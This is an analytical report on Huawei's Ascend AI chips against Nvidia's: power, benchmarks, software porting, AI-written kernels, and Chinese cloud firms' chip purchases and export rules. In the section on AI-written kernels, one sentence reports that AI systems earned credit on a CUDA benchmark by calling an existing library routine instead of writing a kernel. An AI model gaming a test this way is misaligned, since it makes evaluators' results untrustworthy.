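Patel and colleagues argue that chips' inefficiency matters less in China because the country has no shortage of power. They write that since 2011 China has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid. Huawei can therefore use more chips and optics where an American company might have to save electricity.

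Electricity is also cheap compared with the chips. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering a CloudMatrix 384 for a year would cost about $390,000. Its 384 chips would have cost about $5 million at early-2026 prices. Even a more efficient system that cut the power bill by 60% would save less than 5% of the chips' price each year.

But ample electricity only helps Huawei run the chips it can make. The 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would need a little over 2 gigawatts at 1.5 kilowatts each, which is tiny compared with the capacity China has added. Patel and colleagues themselves say China is limited by chips rather than power, and Huawei acknowledges that its production falls short of domestic demand.

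The gap could still narrow if Nvidia's customers ran short of electricity. The 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 would need about 11 gigawatts at the GB200 rack's power per chip. But even if half of them had no electricity, the rest would have about 13 times the computing power of Huawei's entire output.

### Measured performance

The most detailed published results for an Ascend system come from Zuo and colleagues, who ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the chips in a CloudMatrix 384. They compared their results with published figures for Nvidia H100s running SGLang, an open-source inference program, and for DeepSeek's own H800s.

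| Tokens per second per chip | Ascend 910C | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, normal operation | 5,655 | 6,288 | 4,026 |
| Prefill, ideal or near-ideal balance between experts | 6,688 | 7,417 | 7,839 |
| Decode | 1,943 | 2,172 | 1,850 to 2,325 |

The 910C reached about 90% of the H100's speed in both stages, though its peak speed is only three-quarters of the H100's. One reason is that the 910C can do 8-bit integer arithmetic at twice its 16-bit speed, even though it lacks FP8. The team converted the model to 8-bit integers and found little change in its accuracy on 16 benchmarks.

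The comparison has several weaknesses. Huawei and its partner ran the Ascend tests themselves, and the Nvidia figures come from other groups that used somewhat different settings. The prefill speed in the paper's abstract, 6,688 tokens per second, is a projection that assumes work is spread perfectly evenly across the model's experts. The decode figure assumes the model correctly predicts an extra token 70% of the time. It also allows about 50 milliseconds per token, and throughput fell to 538 tokens per second when the limit was cut to 15 milliseconds.

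The H100 was also no longer Nvidia's best chip by then. Epoch AI cites tests in which a GB300 rack delivered between 1,920 and 9,228 tokens per second per chip, depending on the inference software. The test settings differ from Huawei's, so this is only a rough measure of the gap.

Estimates for newer Ascends rely more on modelling. In a leaked talk with investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly equated 16,000 Huawei chips with about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. Cunningham finds this ratio reasonable for inference and calculates that Nvidia's GB300 has about three times the throughput of Huawei's 950DT. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's advantage grows to eight to ten times in training, where arithmetic speed matters more and the whole cluster has to exchange updates.

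Less has been published about training. Huawei has reported about 30% utilisation when training one of its own models on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on more than 50,000 domestic chips without going back to an earlier saved version. It also says that connecting machines with fast links in groups of up to 48 raised training throughput by about 30%. Cunningham infers from the chips' limited memory that Meituan probably used Ascend 910Bs or something similar.

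Meituan's account suggests that Chinese chips can complete a very large training run, but the company didn't disclose how long it took, what utilisation it achieved or how often the chips failed. These gaps make it hard to predict how newer Ascends would perform. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do the main training run for a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, compared with around five for the same number of GB300s. With different assumptions about utilisation and time lost to failures, the Ascend run could take from 33 to 146 days.

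## Software: what keeps developers on Nvidia and what porting takes

Training time on Ascend chips depends on utilisation and failures, both of which depend heavily on software. Nvidia's software advantage is mostly existing code: tested routines, a mature compiler and years of fixes by other users. Developers who move to Ascend have to replace the parts of that code their models need.

### The layers between a model and a chip

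Most AI developers write in PyTorch and never write CUDA code. PyTorch is a framework in which one line of Python can multiply two large matrices. The layers of software beneath PyTorch turn that line into instructions for the chip. The lowest layer consists of kernels, small programs that run on the chip.

| Layer | What it does | On Nvidia | On Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Lets developers describe a model | PyTorch | PyTorch with an adapter, torch_npu |
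| Inference engine | Schedules users' requests and manages memory | vLLM and others | vLLM with a separate plugin, vLLM-Ascend |
| Compiler | Merges and reorders operations | torch.compile | CANN's graph compiler |
| Libraries | Supply tested kernels for common operations | cuBLAS and others | CANN's operator library |
| Kernel languages | Let programmers write new kernels | CUDA, Triton | AscendC, Triton-Ascend |
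| Communication | Moves data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |

Without a compiler, the chip runs each operation separately, writes the result to memory and reads it back for the next operation. Programmers call this eager mode. A compiler can merge several operations into one kernel and keep the intermediate results on the chip.

*TrainBridge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical gap found in moving the training of a small language model from H100s to Ascend 910Cs. One step in the model shifts part of the data by one token. On Nvidia, the compiler removes the copying this involves. CANN's compiler could not produce a working version of the whole program, so the Ascend made every copy. An AI agent then rewrote the step, which cut its time from 2.6 to 0.5 milliseconds.

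New kernels take more effort. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei paper, explains that in AscendC the programmer decides how to cut the data into tiles, when to move each tile between levels of memory and how to keep the chip's separate matrix and vector units busy. New kinds of attention (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones) need new kernels, and new number formats increase the number of versions needed. The paper says that programmers can no longer write kernels by hand fast enough to keep up.

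### Moving one model from CUDA to CANN

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of two models that DeepSeek released in April 2026, has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. vLLM's setup guide, *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, shows how to run a compressed 8-bit version on a single Ascend server.

Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes a harder case. Yu ran the 8-bit model and a larger 16-bit version that also accepts images. The server had 16 Ascend devices with 64 gigabytes each, probably the 16 dies of eight 910Cs. The work went roughly as follows:

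1. Yu patched the vLLM-Ascend plugin in twelve places to make the models start and give correct answers. The plugin set aside memory for the model's attention only if the model was text-only, for example, so the image version started normally and crashed on its first real request.
2. The attention design allowed Yu to split each layer across at most eight devices. To use all 16 for the image version, Yu also divided the layers into two stages. A bug in the hand-over between stages corrupted the output without any error message. The reference setup for the text model has only one stage, so it never runs that code.
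3. Yu switched off several features that speed up inference, because they crashed or gave wrong results with this model. They included a method of sharing work between devices and a fast routine for sending tokens to experts.
4. Under sustained load, kernels sometimes tried to read memory addresses that did not exist, and the service crashed. The error codes did not reveal the cause. Yu ran a separate program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure.

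Both versions eventually worked, and the image version matched or beat its reference scores on two benchmarks. But the 8-bit model's throughput peaked with about four simultaneous request streams and fell when Yu added more. Yu concludes that engineering time, rather than hardware, is the main cost of such a deployment.

The study covers one server and one series of the plugin, with no matching run on Nvidia hardware. Yu also chose models that stress the least-tested code. Later releases have probably fixed some of the bugs, but Yu found that features often worked alone and failed in combination. That problem is harder to fix because each new model can bring combinations that nobody has tested.

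### How software can change which chip is faster

The speed a customer gets from a chip is its peak speed multiplied by its utilisation:

useful performance = peak performance × utilisation

Chen and colleagues' results show how much utilisation can vary. They trained the same small model to the same accuracy on eight H100s and on eight 910Cs. The 910C's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 76% of the H100's. Every run did the same training, so dividing a 910C run's speed relative to the H100's by 0.76 gives its relative utilisation.

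| Program | Training time (seconds) | Speed relative to compiled H100 | Peak relative to H100 | Implied relative utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, compiled | 128 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H100, eager mode | 338 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 910C, first port | 563 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 910C, tuned by a general coding agent | 419 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 910C, tuned with TrainBridge | 283 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

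Despite its lower peak speed, the tuned 910C is faster than an H100 running in eager mode, but it is much slower than an H100 running a compiled program. A buyer who compared only peak speeds would miss both results.

The table also separates the effect of hardware from that of software. The first port took 4.4 times as long as the compiled H100 program. The 910C's lower peak speed accounts for a factor of 1.3 (1 ÷ 0.76), which leaves a factor of 3.3 for lower utilisation. Tuning cut that to 1.7. On four other training tasks, tuning reduced the 910C's average time from 2.8 times the H100's to 1.5 times, close to the 1.3 that peak speed alone would predict. These tests used small models on at most eight chips, so they provide little evidence about the network and reliability problems of a large cluster.

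A much-quoted figure from DeepSeek also reflects both hardware and software. In early 2025, its researchers reportedly found that the 910C delivered 60% of the H100's performance in inference. McGuire also describes the H100 as 60% better, which would put the 910C at 62.5% (1 ÷ 1.6). Given the 910C's peak performance, the 60% figure implies that its utilisation was about four-fifths of the H100's. DeepSeek does not appear to have published which model, settings or number of chips it tested, so it is unclear why Zuo and colleagues later measured about 90%. The software may have improved, or the later test may have been more favourable to Huawei.

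### Why nobody can give the software lag in years

Epoch AI says that CANN remains years behind CUDA, but there is no agreed way to measure a software gap in years. Analysts can date a hardware gap by looking up when Nvidia first reached a given speed. That method doesn't work for software because the CUDA of 2020 never had to run a model from 2026, so analysts rely on proxies, which give conflicting results.

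Utilisation in training is the measure closest to what a buyer cares about, but it can be higher on Ascend even when the Nvidia chip does more work. Huawei reported about 30% on Ascend for one of its own models, and a team in Shenzhen reached 34% with DeepSeek's largest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pretraining, the main training run, on Nvidia's B300. A faster chip is harder to use fully. At 21% of its peak, each B300 still does about 470 trillion useful operations per second, compared with about 260 trillion for a 910C at 34%.

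Developers also count operations differently. The Beam figure leaves out the core attention calculation, which was only about 2% of that model's total operations. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which covers both Ascends and H100s, includes this calculation, which makes up 26.5% of the arithmetic in one small model. Two utilisation figures are comparable only if they come from similar models and use the same counting method.

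Another proxy is the share of operations for which a platform has a fast kernel. *A Case Study of Selected PTQ Baselines for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that Ascend lacked an optimised fast Hadamard transform, a calculation that some methods of compressing models depend on. A simple count would give that gap the same weight whether one developer needed the transform or thousands did. It would also miss Yu's problems with combinations of features.

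Huawei does best on how soon a new model runs on its chips. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese chipmakers had adapted DeepSeek-V4 to their chips by its release day, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's own inference program, TensorRT-LLM, did not work well with the model and had to repair part of it. But Huawei had worked closely with DeepSeek, and a launch-day demonstration is an easy test to pass. Yu's account of the twelve patches appeared in July, eleven weeks after the release.

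Developer counts are the vaguest proxy, because someone who writes only PyTorch could count for both platforms or for neither. The amount of public code may be more informative. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) found that language models were far worse at writing AscendC than CUDA, and attributed this to how little AscendC was in their training data. That suggests far fewer people write and share Ascend kernels than CUDA kernels.

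### What Chinese developers have run on Ascend

The best-known cases differ in how much of the work Ascend chips did.

| Model | Work done on Ascend | Chips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2 | Attempted training | Not public | No completed run |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Part of training, according to Huawei | Not public | Model released |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Post-training by a Huawei-led team | At least 1,000 910Cs | 34% utilisation |
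| GLM-5 | Inference | One server in the published example | Model runs with 4-bit parameters |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Full training by Huawei | About 6,000 | About 30% utilisation |

DeepSeek's failed R2 run is the strongest evidence of immature software, because the company had expert help. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent its own engineers, but they still could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

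Reports conflict on how much of V4's training used Huawei chips. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors to train the model. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reports Huawei's narrower claim that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training. The narrower claim is more believable, since Huawei had good reason to claim more if it could. The South China Morning Post reports that Huawei's announcement about adapting its full range of large systems to V4 concerned inference.

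Even all of V4-Flash would have been a small part of the project, at about 20% of the pretraining arithmetic for V4-Flash and V4-Pro combined. That arithmetic is roughly proportional to the parameters used per token multiplied by the number of tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives 13 billion parameters and 32 trillion tokens for Flash, and 49 billion and 33 trillion for Pro.

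DeepSeek did test one important component on both companies' chips, a kernel that sends tokens to experts while the chip calculates, so that the chip spends less time waiting. DeepSeek reports that general inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with this kernel as with strong alternatives that lack the overlap. DeepSeek published only the CUDA version.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, gives the clearest account of what tuning can achieve. The team took V4-Pro, a finished model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and trained it further for a specialised task (post-training). It used at least 1,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.

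With the publicly available training recipe, utilisation was only 11.67%. Communication took about half of the chips' working time. Much of the calculation was inefficient too:

- The slowest kernel, which computes part of the model's attention, took 17% of calculation time. Its vector units did arithmetic for less than a tenth of that time, because the kernel mostly moved data around.
- Each training step launched more than 200,000 kernels. Most of them finished within 20 microseconds, and the many small steps caused extra trips to memory.

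The team divided the model differently across chips, overlapped more communication with calculation, merged small kernels and rewrote slow ones. These changes raised utilisation to 34.22%, so the same hardware did nearly three times as much useful work. The result is good evidence that Ascends can handle a very large model, but weaker evidence about pretraining. The team trained on only about 10,000 specialised question-and-answer examples, while pretraining lasts much longer and gives chips more time to fail.

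The Chinese company Zhipu adapted its GLM-5 model to seven Chinese chip platforms. Some accounts say it also trained the model on Huawei chips, but the chapter on Chinese chips in the model's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes inference. For Huawei's Ascend, Zhipu stored the parameters in 4 bits to fit the 750-billion-parameter model onto one server and wrote custom kernels for attention. Zhipu says the server performs about as well as two-GPU "international clusters", but it doesn't name the GPU, so the comparison is hard to use.

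Huawei's Pangu models show what Ascend chips can do when their maker also designs the model. For *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei simulated different model shapes and chose one that suited its hardware. Ascend chips have a lot of computing power relative to their memory and network bandwidth, which favours models with wide layers. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that software changes raised training utilisation by 35% in relative terms. Outside developers cannot count on starting at Pangu's 30% utilisation, since V4-Pro, whose architecture Huawei did not design, started at less than 12%.

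### What could shorten the lead

Huawei has open-sourced many CANN components and is connecting Ascend to PyTorch, Triton and vLLM. It has also committed tens of thousands of chips to outside developers, according to Epoch AI. Open code would have helped Yu, who could repair the plugin but could not trace the crashes inside compiled kernels.

Code that works on a different chip may still run slowly. Triton lets programmers write kernels in a form of Python and can generate code for both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. *SLAI T-Rex* reports that its Triton kernels gave correct results on Ascend but used the on-chip memory poorly. After tuning, one ran almost twelve times as fast.

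The Ascend 950 also makes programming Huawei's chips more like programming in CUDA. On earlier Ascends, programmers wrote instructions that acted on whole blocks of numbers, an approach called SIMD (single instruction, multiple data). The 950 adds support for CUDA's approach, SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), in which the programmer writes code for one element and the hardware runs many copies at once. Epoch AI points out that Huawei used chip area for this feature even while making its dies smaller, which suggests that the company considers programming difficulty a serious handicap.

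SIMT should make CUDA code easier to translate, but the fastest CUDA kernels rely on details of Nvidia's chips and would still need rewriting. Chen, Yu and *SLAI T-Rex* all used the older 910 series, so their results don't include any benefit from SIMT.

Feedback from demanding customers could matter more in the long run. Epoch AI argues that leading AI companies improved CUDA by pushing Nvidia's chips to their limits and exposing weak points. Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei, because they are short of computing power, export controls push their work onto its Ascend chips, and they tend to publish their methods. The main obstacle is that they still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

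DeepSeek gives such feedback in its report on V4. It calculates that 1 GB/s of network bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations per second is enough to hide the communication between V4-Pro's experts behind computation, and advises chip designers not to add much more. The Ascend 950DT can send 1,000 GB/s, enough for about six times its peak FP8 speed. By this reasoning, Huawei could use less silicon for links and more for arithmetic, at least for traffic between nearby chips.

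### AI-written kernels

AI systems that write kernels could reduce the expert labour that porting needs. Kernels suit them well because a computer can automatically check a kernel's correctness and speed.

In mid-2025, language models almost never succeeded at writing Ascend kernels in *MultiKernelBench*, which gave them one worked example. Later systems gave the models more help. *AscendCraft* (2026) has the model write in a simpler language and then translates the result into AscendC. EvoKernel, the system in *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (2026), uses a memory of earlier attempts to guide new ones. *From Experience to Expertise* (2026) also uses memory, built up over 88 tasks, and then tests the system on operations from a different library.

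| Study | Date | Result on Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| *MultiKernelBench* | July 2025 | Best model wrote 2.5% of kernels correctly at the first attempt |
| *AscendCraft* | January 2026 | 46.2% of kernels at least matched PyTorch's eager mode; 82.7% reached a fifth of its speed |
| *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* | March 2026 | Correct kernels rose from 11% to 83%, as Gao and colleagues report |
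| *From Experience to Expertise* | September 2026 | GLM-5.2 solved 11 operations and GLM-5.3 solved 13; on the shared 11, median speed was 3.3 and 7.3 times that of PyTorch on Ascend |

The studies use different tasks and allow different numbers of retries, so the table does not show a single rate of progress. But the improvement since mid-2025 is too large for those differences to explain. In *From Experience to Expertise*, moving to the next version of the same Chinese model more than doubled the median speed.

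Large speedups partly reflect slow starting points. A kernel seven times as fast as PyTorch's version may still be far from the chip's limit. Gao and colleagues' benchmark therefore grades 53 operations against a calculated hardware limit. It also guards against cheating, since AI systems have earned credit on an earlier CUDA benchmark by calling an existing library routine instead of writing a kernel. But it runs on the older 910B and does not yet cover FP8 or FP4, which the Ascend 950 introduced. *AscendGYM* (2026), a newer benchmark, uses 48 kernels from real training and inference work and weighs the speedup against the cost of the AI that produced it.

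Speed gains are smaller on a real model than on isolated kernels. *SLAI T-Rex* describes an agent that corrected and tuned 14 operations, doubling their speed on average. The agent made the slowest attention kernel only 1.24 times as fast, which saves about 3% of total calculation time.

Nvidia's developers can use the same AI tools, but Huawei probably has more to gain for now, because many of the improvements Ascend needs already exist in CUDA and an agent can copy the ideas behind them. TrainBridge does this by showing the agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, what the compiler changed in the Nvidia version of a program. In a single 12-hour test, this cut the 910C's training time from 563 seconds to 285. An agent that saw only measurements from the Ascend reached about 334 seconds, achieving more than four-fifths of the improvement without help from Nvidia's software.

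## Chips that Chinese cloud firms buy or design for use in China

Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu are among China's largest buyers of AI chips. In data centres inside China, they can legally use Nvidia chips that the US and Chinese governments both allow, chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei, and chips they design themselves. None of the four publishes how many chips it owns, so the evidence comes from suppliers' accounts, executives' answers on earnings calls, anonymous sources and market researchers' estimates, and these often disagree.

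### The chips Nvidia made for China

The October 2022 rules applied to a chip only if it exceeded set speeds for both arithmetic and links to other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in AI arithmetic but had slower links. Chinese companies stocked up on Nvidia chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. In October 2023 the United States removed the link-speed criterion, which brought both chips under the ban. A month later Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors that the company had enough chips to develop a couple more generations of its Hunyuan model.

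Nvidia's next version for China, the H20, does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed, but its memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s is higher than the H100's, so it suits the decode stage of inference. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use (NVIDIA, 2025).

Washington later agreed to grant licences, but by then Beijing was discouraging purchases. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20. By November, licensed H20 sales had brought Nvidia only about $50 million. In *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025), Colette Kress said large orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

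### Two governments and the H200

The H200, which the Trump administration approved for export to China in December 2025, does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), a January 2026 rule capped shipments to China at half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers for domestic use. Each chip also had to pass through the United States for independent testing, and it incurred a 25% tariff on the way.

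By 11 May 2026, Washington had licensed 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs (AMD's equivalent) for Chinese companies under this rule, out of more than 3.4 million requested. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026) reports these figures from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000 and Baidu 43,000. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the licences covered at least as much computing power as all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

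Most of those chips never reached mainland China, because Beijing also had to approve them. The two governments' conditions conflicted at first. Washington required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware.

Beijing relaxed its position slightly in July, when officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference. The total might be under 200,000, according to a report by The Information summarised in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, decides on each purchase separately. It steered most of the chips to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according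 to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

### How many H200s arrived

No official source gives the number of H200s delivered to mainland China. The available figures measure different stages of a sale.

| Stage | Figure | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| US licences, to 11 May 2026 | 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs | Government data released by a congressional committee |
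| Nvidia's H200 sales to China, quarter to July 2026 | Under 1% of data-centre revenue | Nvidia's earnings call |
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August | About 10,000 each | Two unnamed people, via the Financial Times |
| Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper chips to China, quarter to 25 October | $2.4 billion | Nvidia's earnings call |
| Delivered to "several" large internet companies by November | About 10,000 each | One unnamed person, via Reuters |
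| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 | Two unnamed people, via Reuters |

Nvidia's revenue gives a rough upper limit on the number of H200s it sold to China. Data-centre revenue in the quarter to July was $89 billion, and H200 sales to China were less than 1% of that, or under $890 million, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Adding the next quarter's $2.4 billion gives less than $3.3 billion. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, Nvidia sold at most about 95,000 to 130,000.

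The number that reached the mainland is probably lower. The $2.4 billion covers the whole Hopper generation, not just the H200, and some of the chips sold may still be in Hong Kong. If "several" companies means three to five, the known deliveries total 30,000 to 50,000. CNA also reports small shipments through intermediaries but gives no number. A reasonable estimate is therefore several tens of thousands, which is at most about a tenth of Huawei's output for the year in H100-equivalents.

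At the same assumed prices, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion to $21 billion, several times what Nvidia had recorded in sales, so Nvidia or its partners probably still owned most of them. If Beijing let them all in, they would add about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei produces in a year.

Nvidia stopped shipping Hopper chips to China in November. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Kress gave no reason. The lost sales are small for Nvidia, since $2.4 billion was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion it earned from data centres that quarter. Three days later, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected no change in American policy on the H200 (*Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*, International Business Times).

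世界新聞網's *貝森特：Nvidia晶片Ｈ200賣中國的政策不變* reports that Bessent also said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. That may describe Beijing's policy, but prices suggest Chinese companies still want the chip. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan ($900,000), about three times the price a year earlier.

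### Millions of orders for a weaker Nvidia card

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation graphics card that Nvidia can sell in China. Two people told Reuters that the cards cost about $11,400 each, which makes the orders worth more than $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The companies mainly want the cards for inference. Unlike the H200, the cards were not designed to work together in large numbers.

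One source said that Nvidia had told partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they ordered. For the three companies, that would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Deliveries begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent Order Over $35 Bln Of Nvidia Chips* (2026).

Orders are also a poor measure of demand during a shortage, because buyers who expect to receive only a fraction of their order have a reason to ask for more than they need. Still, companies content with Chinese inference chips would have little reason to place these orders.

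### The Chinese suppliers

Huawei sells more AI chips than any other Chinese company, but Alibaba's T-Head is now a substantial supplier too. The table takes 2025 shipments from Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* and figures for the first half of 2026 from the market researcher IDC, as reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). For the last three companies, the 2026 units are IDC's rounded market shares multiplied by its total of 2.008 million.

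| Designer | Shipped in 2025 | Shipped in first half of 2026 | Share of units, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | About 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | About 116,000 | About 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | About 116,000 | About 80,000 | 4% |

Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half of 2026 to reach Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million for the year. That is plausible, since Huawei planned to start full-scale shipments of the Ascend 950PR then. Cambricon is much further from the 500,000 chips it hoped to sell in 2026, which is about five times what it shipped in the first six months.

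These shipment figures cover all customers, including government agencies and telecoms companies, so they don't show how many chips each cloud firm bought from each supplier. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's revenue forecast of $12 billion for 2026 is based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, but Huawei has not published a breakdown.

### Tencent

Tencent's executives have been unusually open about what Chinese chips are good enough for. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, told analysts in November 2026 that Tencent's cloud business mostly runs inference, and that a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips could handle it. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's Lau was less confident about training. Lau said new US limits on computing power abroad would delay the next Hunyuan model and set back "everyone"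 in China.

Mitchell's explanation involves models as much as chips. Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports him saying that small, efficient models such as Tencent's Hy4 flash produce far more tokens per second on Chinese chips than the company had expected a year earlier. A company that mostly serves larger models might need many more chips for the same number of users. Tencent had a reason to reassure investors two days after the new controls, but Lau's admission about training makes the claim about inference more believable.

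Tencent is a large shareholder and the biggest customer of Enflame, a Shanghai AI chip designer, but it has no major chip business of its own like T-Head or Kunlunxin. Enflame isn't among the leading suppliers in IDC's figures for early 2026, so it probably meets only a small part of Tencent's needs.

Tencent's capital spending rose to 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier. It had spent 79 billion yuan in all of 2025, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*.

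### Alibaba

Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the same quarter, up 60%. It has gone furthest in using its own designs. T-Head, which Alibaba plans to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange, unveiled the Zhenwu 810E in January 2026. Tom's Hardware describes the chip as largely comparable to Nvidia's H20, but with less than a quarter of the memory bandwidth.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts in November 2026 that T-Head's current chips could already fully support the training of very large models. The claim is plausible as far as memory goes. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 terabytes, plus space for intermediate results. About 170 of T-Head's 810E chips, with 96 gigabytes each, could hold the 16 terabytes. It is less clear whether enough of the chips can work together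 reliably to finish the training in a useful time.

Some evidence supports Wu's statement. The Information reported in September 2025 that Alibaba had begun training its smaller models on its own chips. Meituan's training run on more than 50,000 Chinese chips also makes a very large run on T-Head hardware conceivable, though Meituan probably used Huawei's chips. But Alibaba does not appear to have published the number of chips, training time or utilisation for any large model trained on T-Head hardware. Without those figures, Wu's statement is hard to verify, and he has a reason to promote T-Head because he is preparing to sell shares in the subsidiary.

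Alibaba obtained US licences for 75,000 H200s or MI325Xs, which suggests that T-Head cannot yet meet Alibaba's needs. If T-Head's 810E really matches the H20 in arithmetic speed, Alibaba would need about 500,000 of them to equal 75,000 H200s, nearly twice as many cards as T-Head shipped in 2025.

On the same call, Wu said he expected T-Head to increase production in 2027 or 2028, and that Alibaba would not have better control over how quickly it develops new models until then. He thought it was too early to judge how the new US rules would affect Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. He also warned that growth in cloud revenue could slow from 53% in the latest quarter to between 30% and 45%. These remarks suggest that Alibaba is more worried about the supply of T-Head chips than about the performance of each chip.

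### ByteDance

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is private and doesn't hold public earnings calls, so most of what outsiders know about its chips comes from unnamed sources. It received about 10,000 H200s in the summer of 2026 and is one of the three companies that ordered the RTX PRO 5500. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that ByteDance was Cambricon's largest customer. Even if ByteDance had bought every chip Cambricon shipped in the first half of 2026, it would have received only about 100,000.

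Reuters reported in February 2026 that ByteDance was also designing an AI chip for inference and had discussed production with Samsung. ByteDance said information about the project was inaccurate but did not explain what was wrong. If the report is right, US rules would be a serious obstacle to making the chip at Samsung, and ByteDance would have to compete with Huawei for capacity if it used SMIC instead.

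The best indication of ByteDance's spending is a December 2025 Financial Times report that it planned to invest about 160 billion yuan in 2026, including 85 billion on AI processors. This is more informative than Tencent's or Alibaba's totals because it separates chips from other spending. But it is weaker evidence, because it describes a budget made before the H200 rules took effect, and the plans may have changed.

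### Baidu

Baidu has designed AI chips through its subsidiary Kunlunxin for longer than most of its rivals. Kunlunxin planned to launch the M100 in 2026 and the M300 in 2027. It offers software that translates CUDA code to run on its chips, and Baidu has adapted its AI framework, PaddlePaddle, to them. A company that controls the chip, framework and model can tune all three together, much as Huawei did with Pangu.

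The evidence of large clusters is more direct for Baidu than for Alibaba. Baidu said in April 2025 that it had switched on a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun P800 chips, and The Information reported that September that Baidu was testing the P800 for training new versions of its Ernie model. A working cluster does not prove that Baidu has completed a training run on it. Baidu also obtained US licences for 43,000 H200s or MI325Xs, so it wanted American chips too.

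### What capital spending leaves out

Tencent's and Alibaba's spending totals are some of the most reliable figures on Chinese computing because they come from published results, but they give little detail about chips. Together the two companies reported about 132 billion yuan ($20 billion) for the third quarter of 2026, while Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips for the whole year. Even if the two had bought every chip in that forecast, about two-fifths of their spending would have gone to other suppliers, other equipment or later deliveries.

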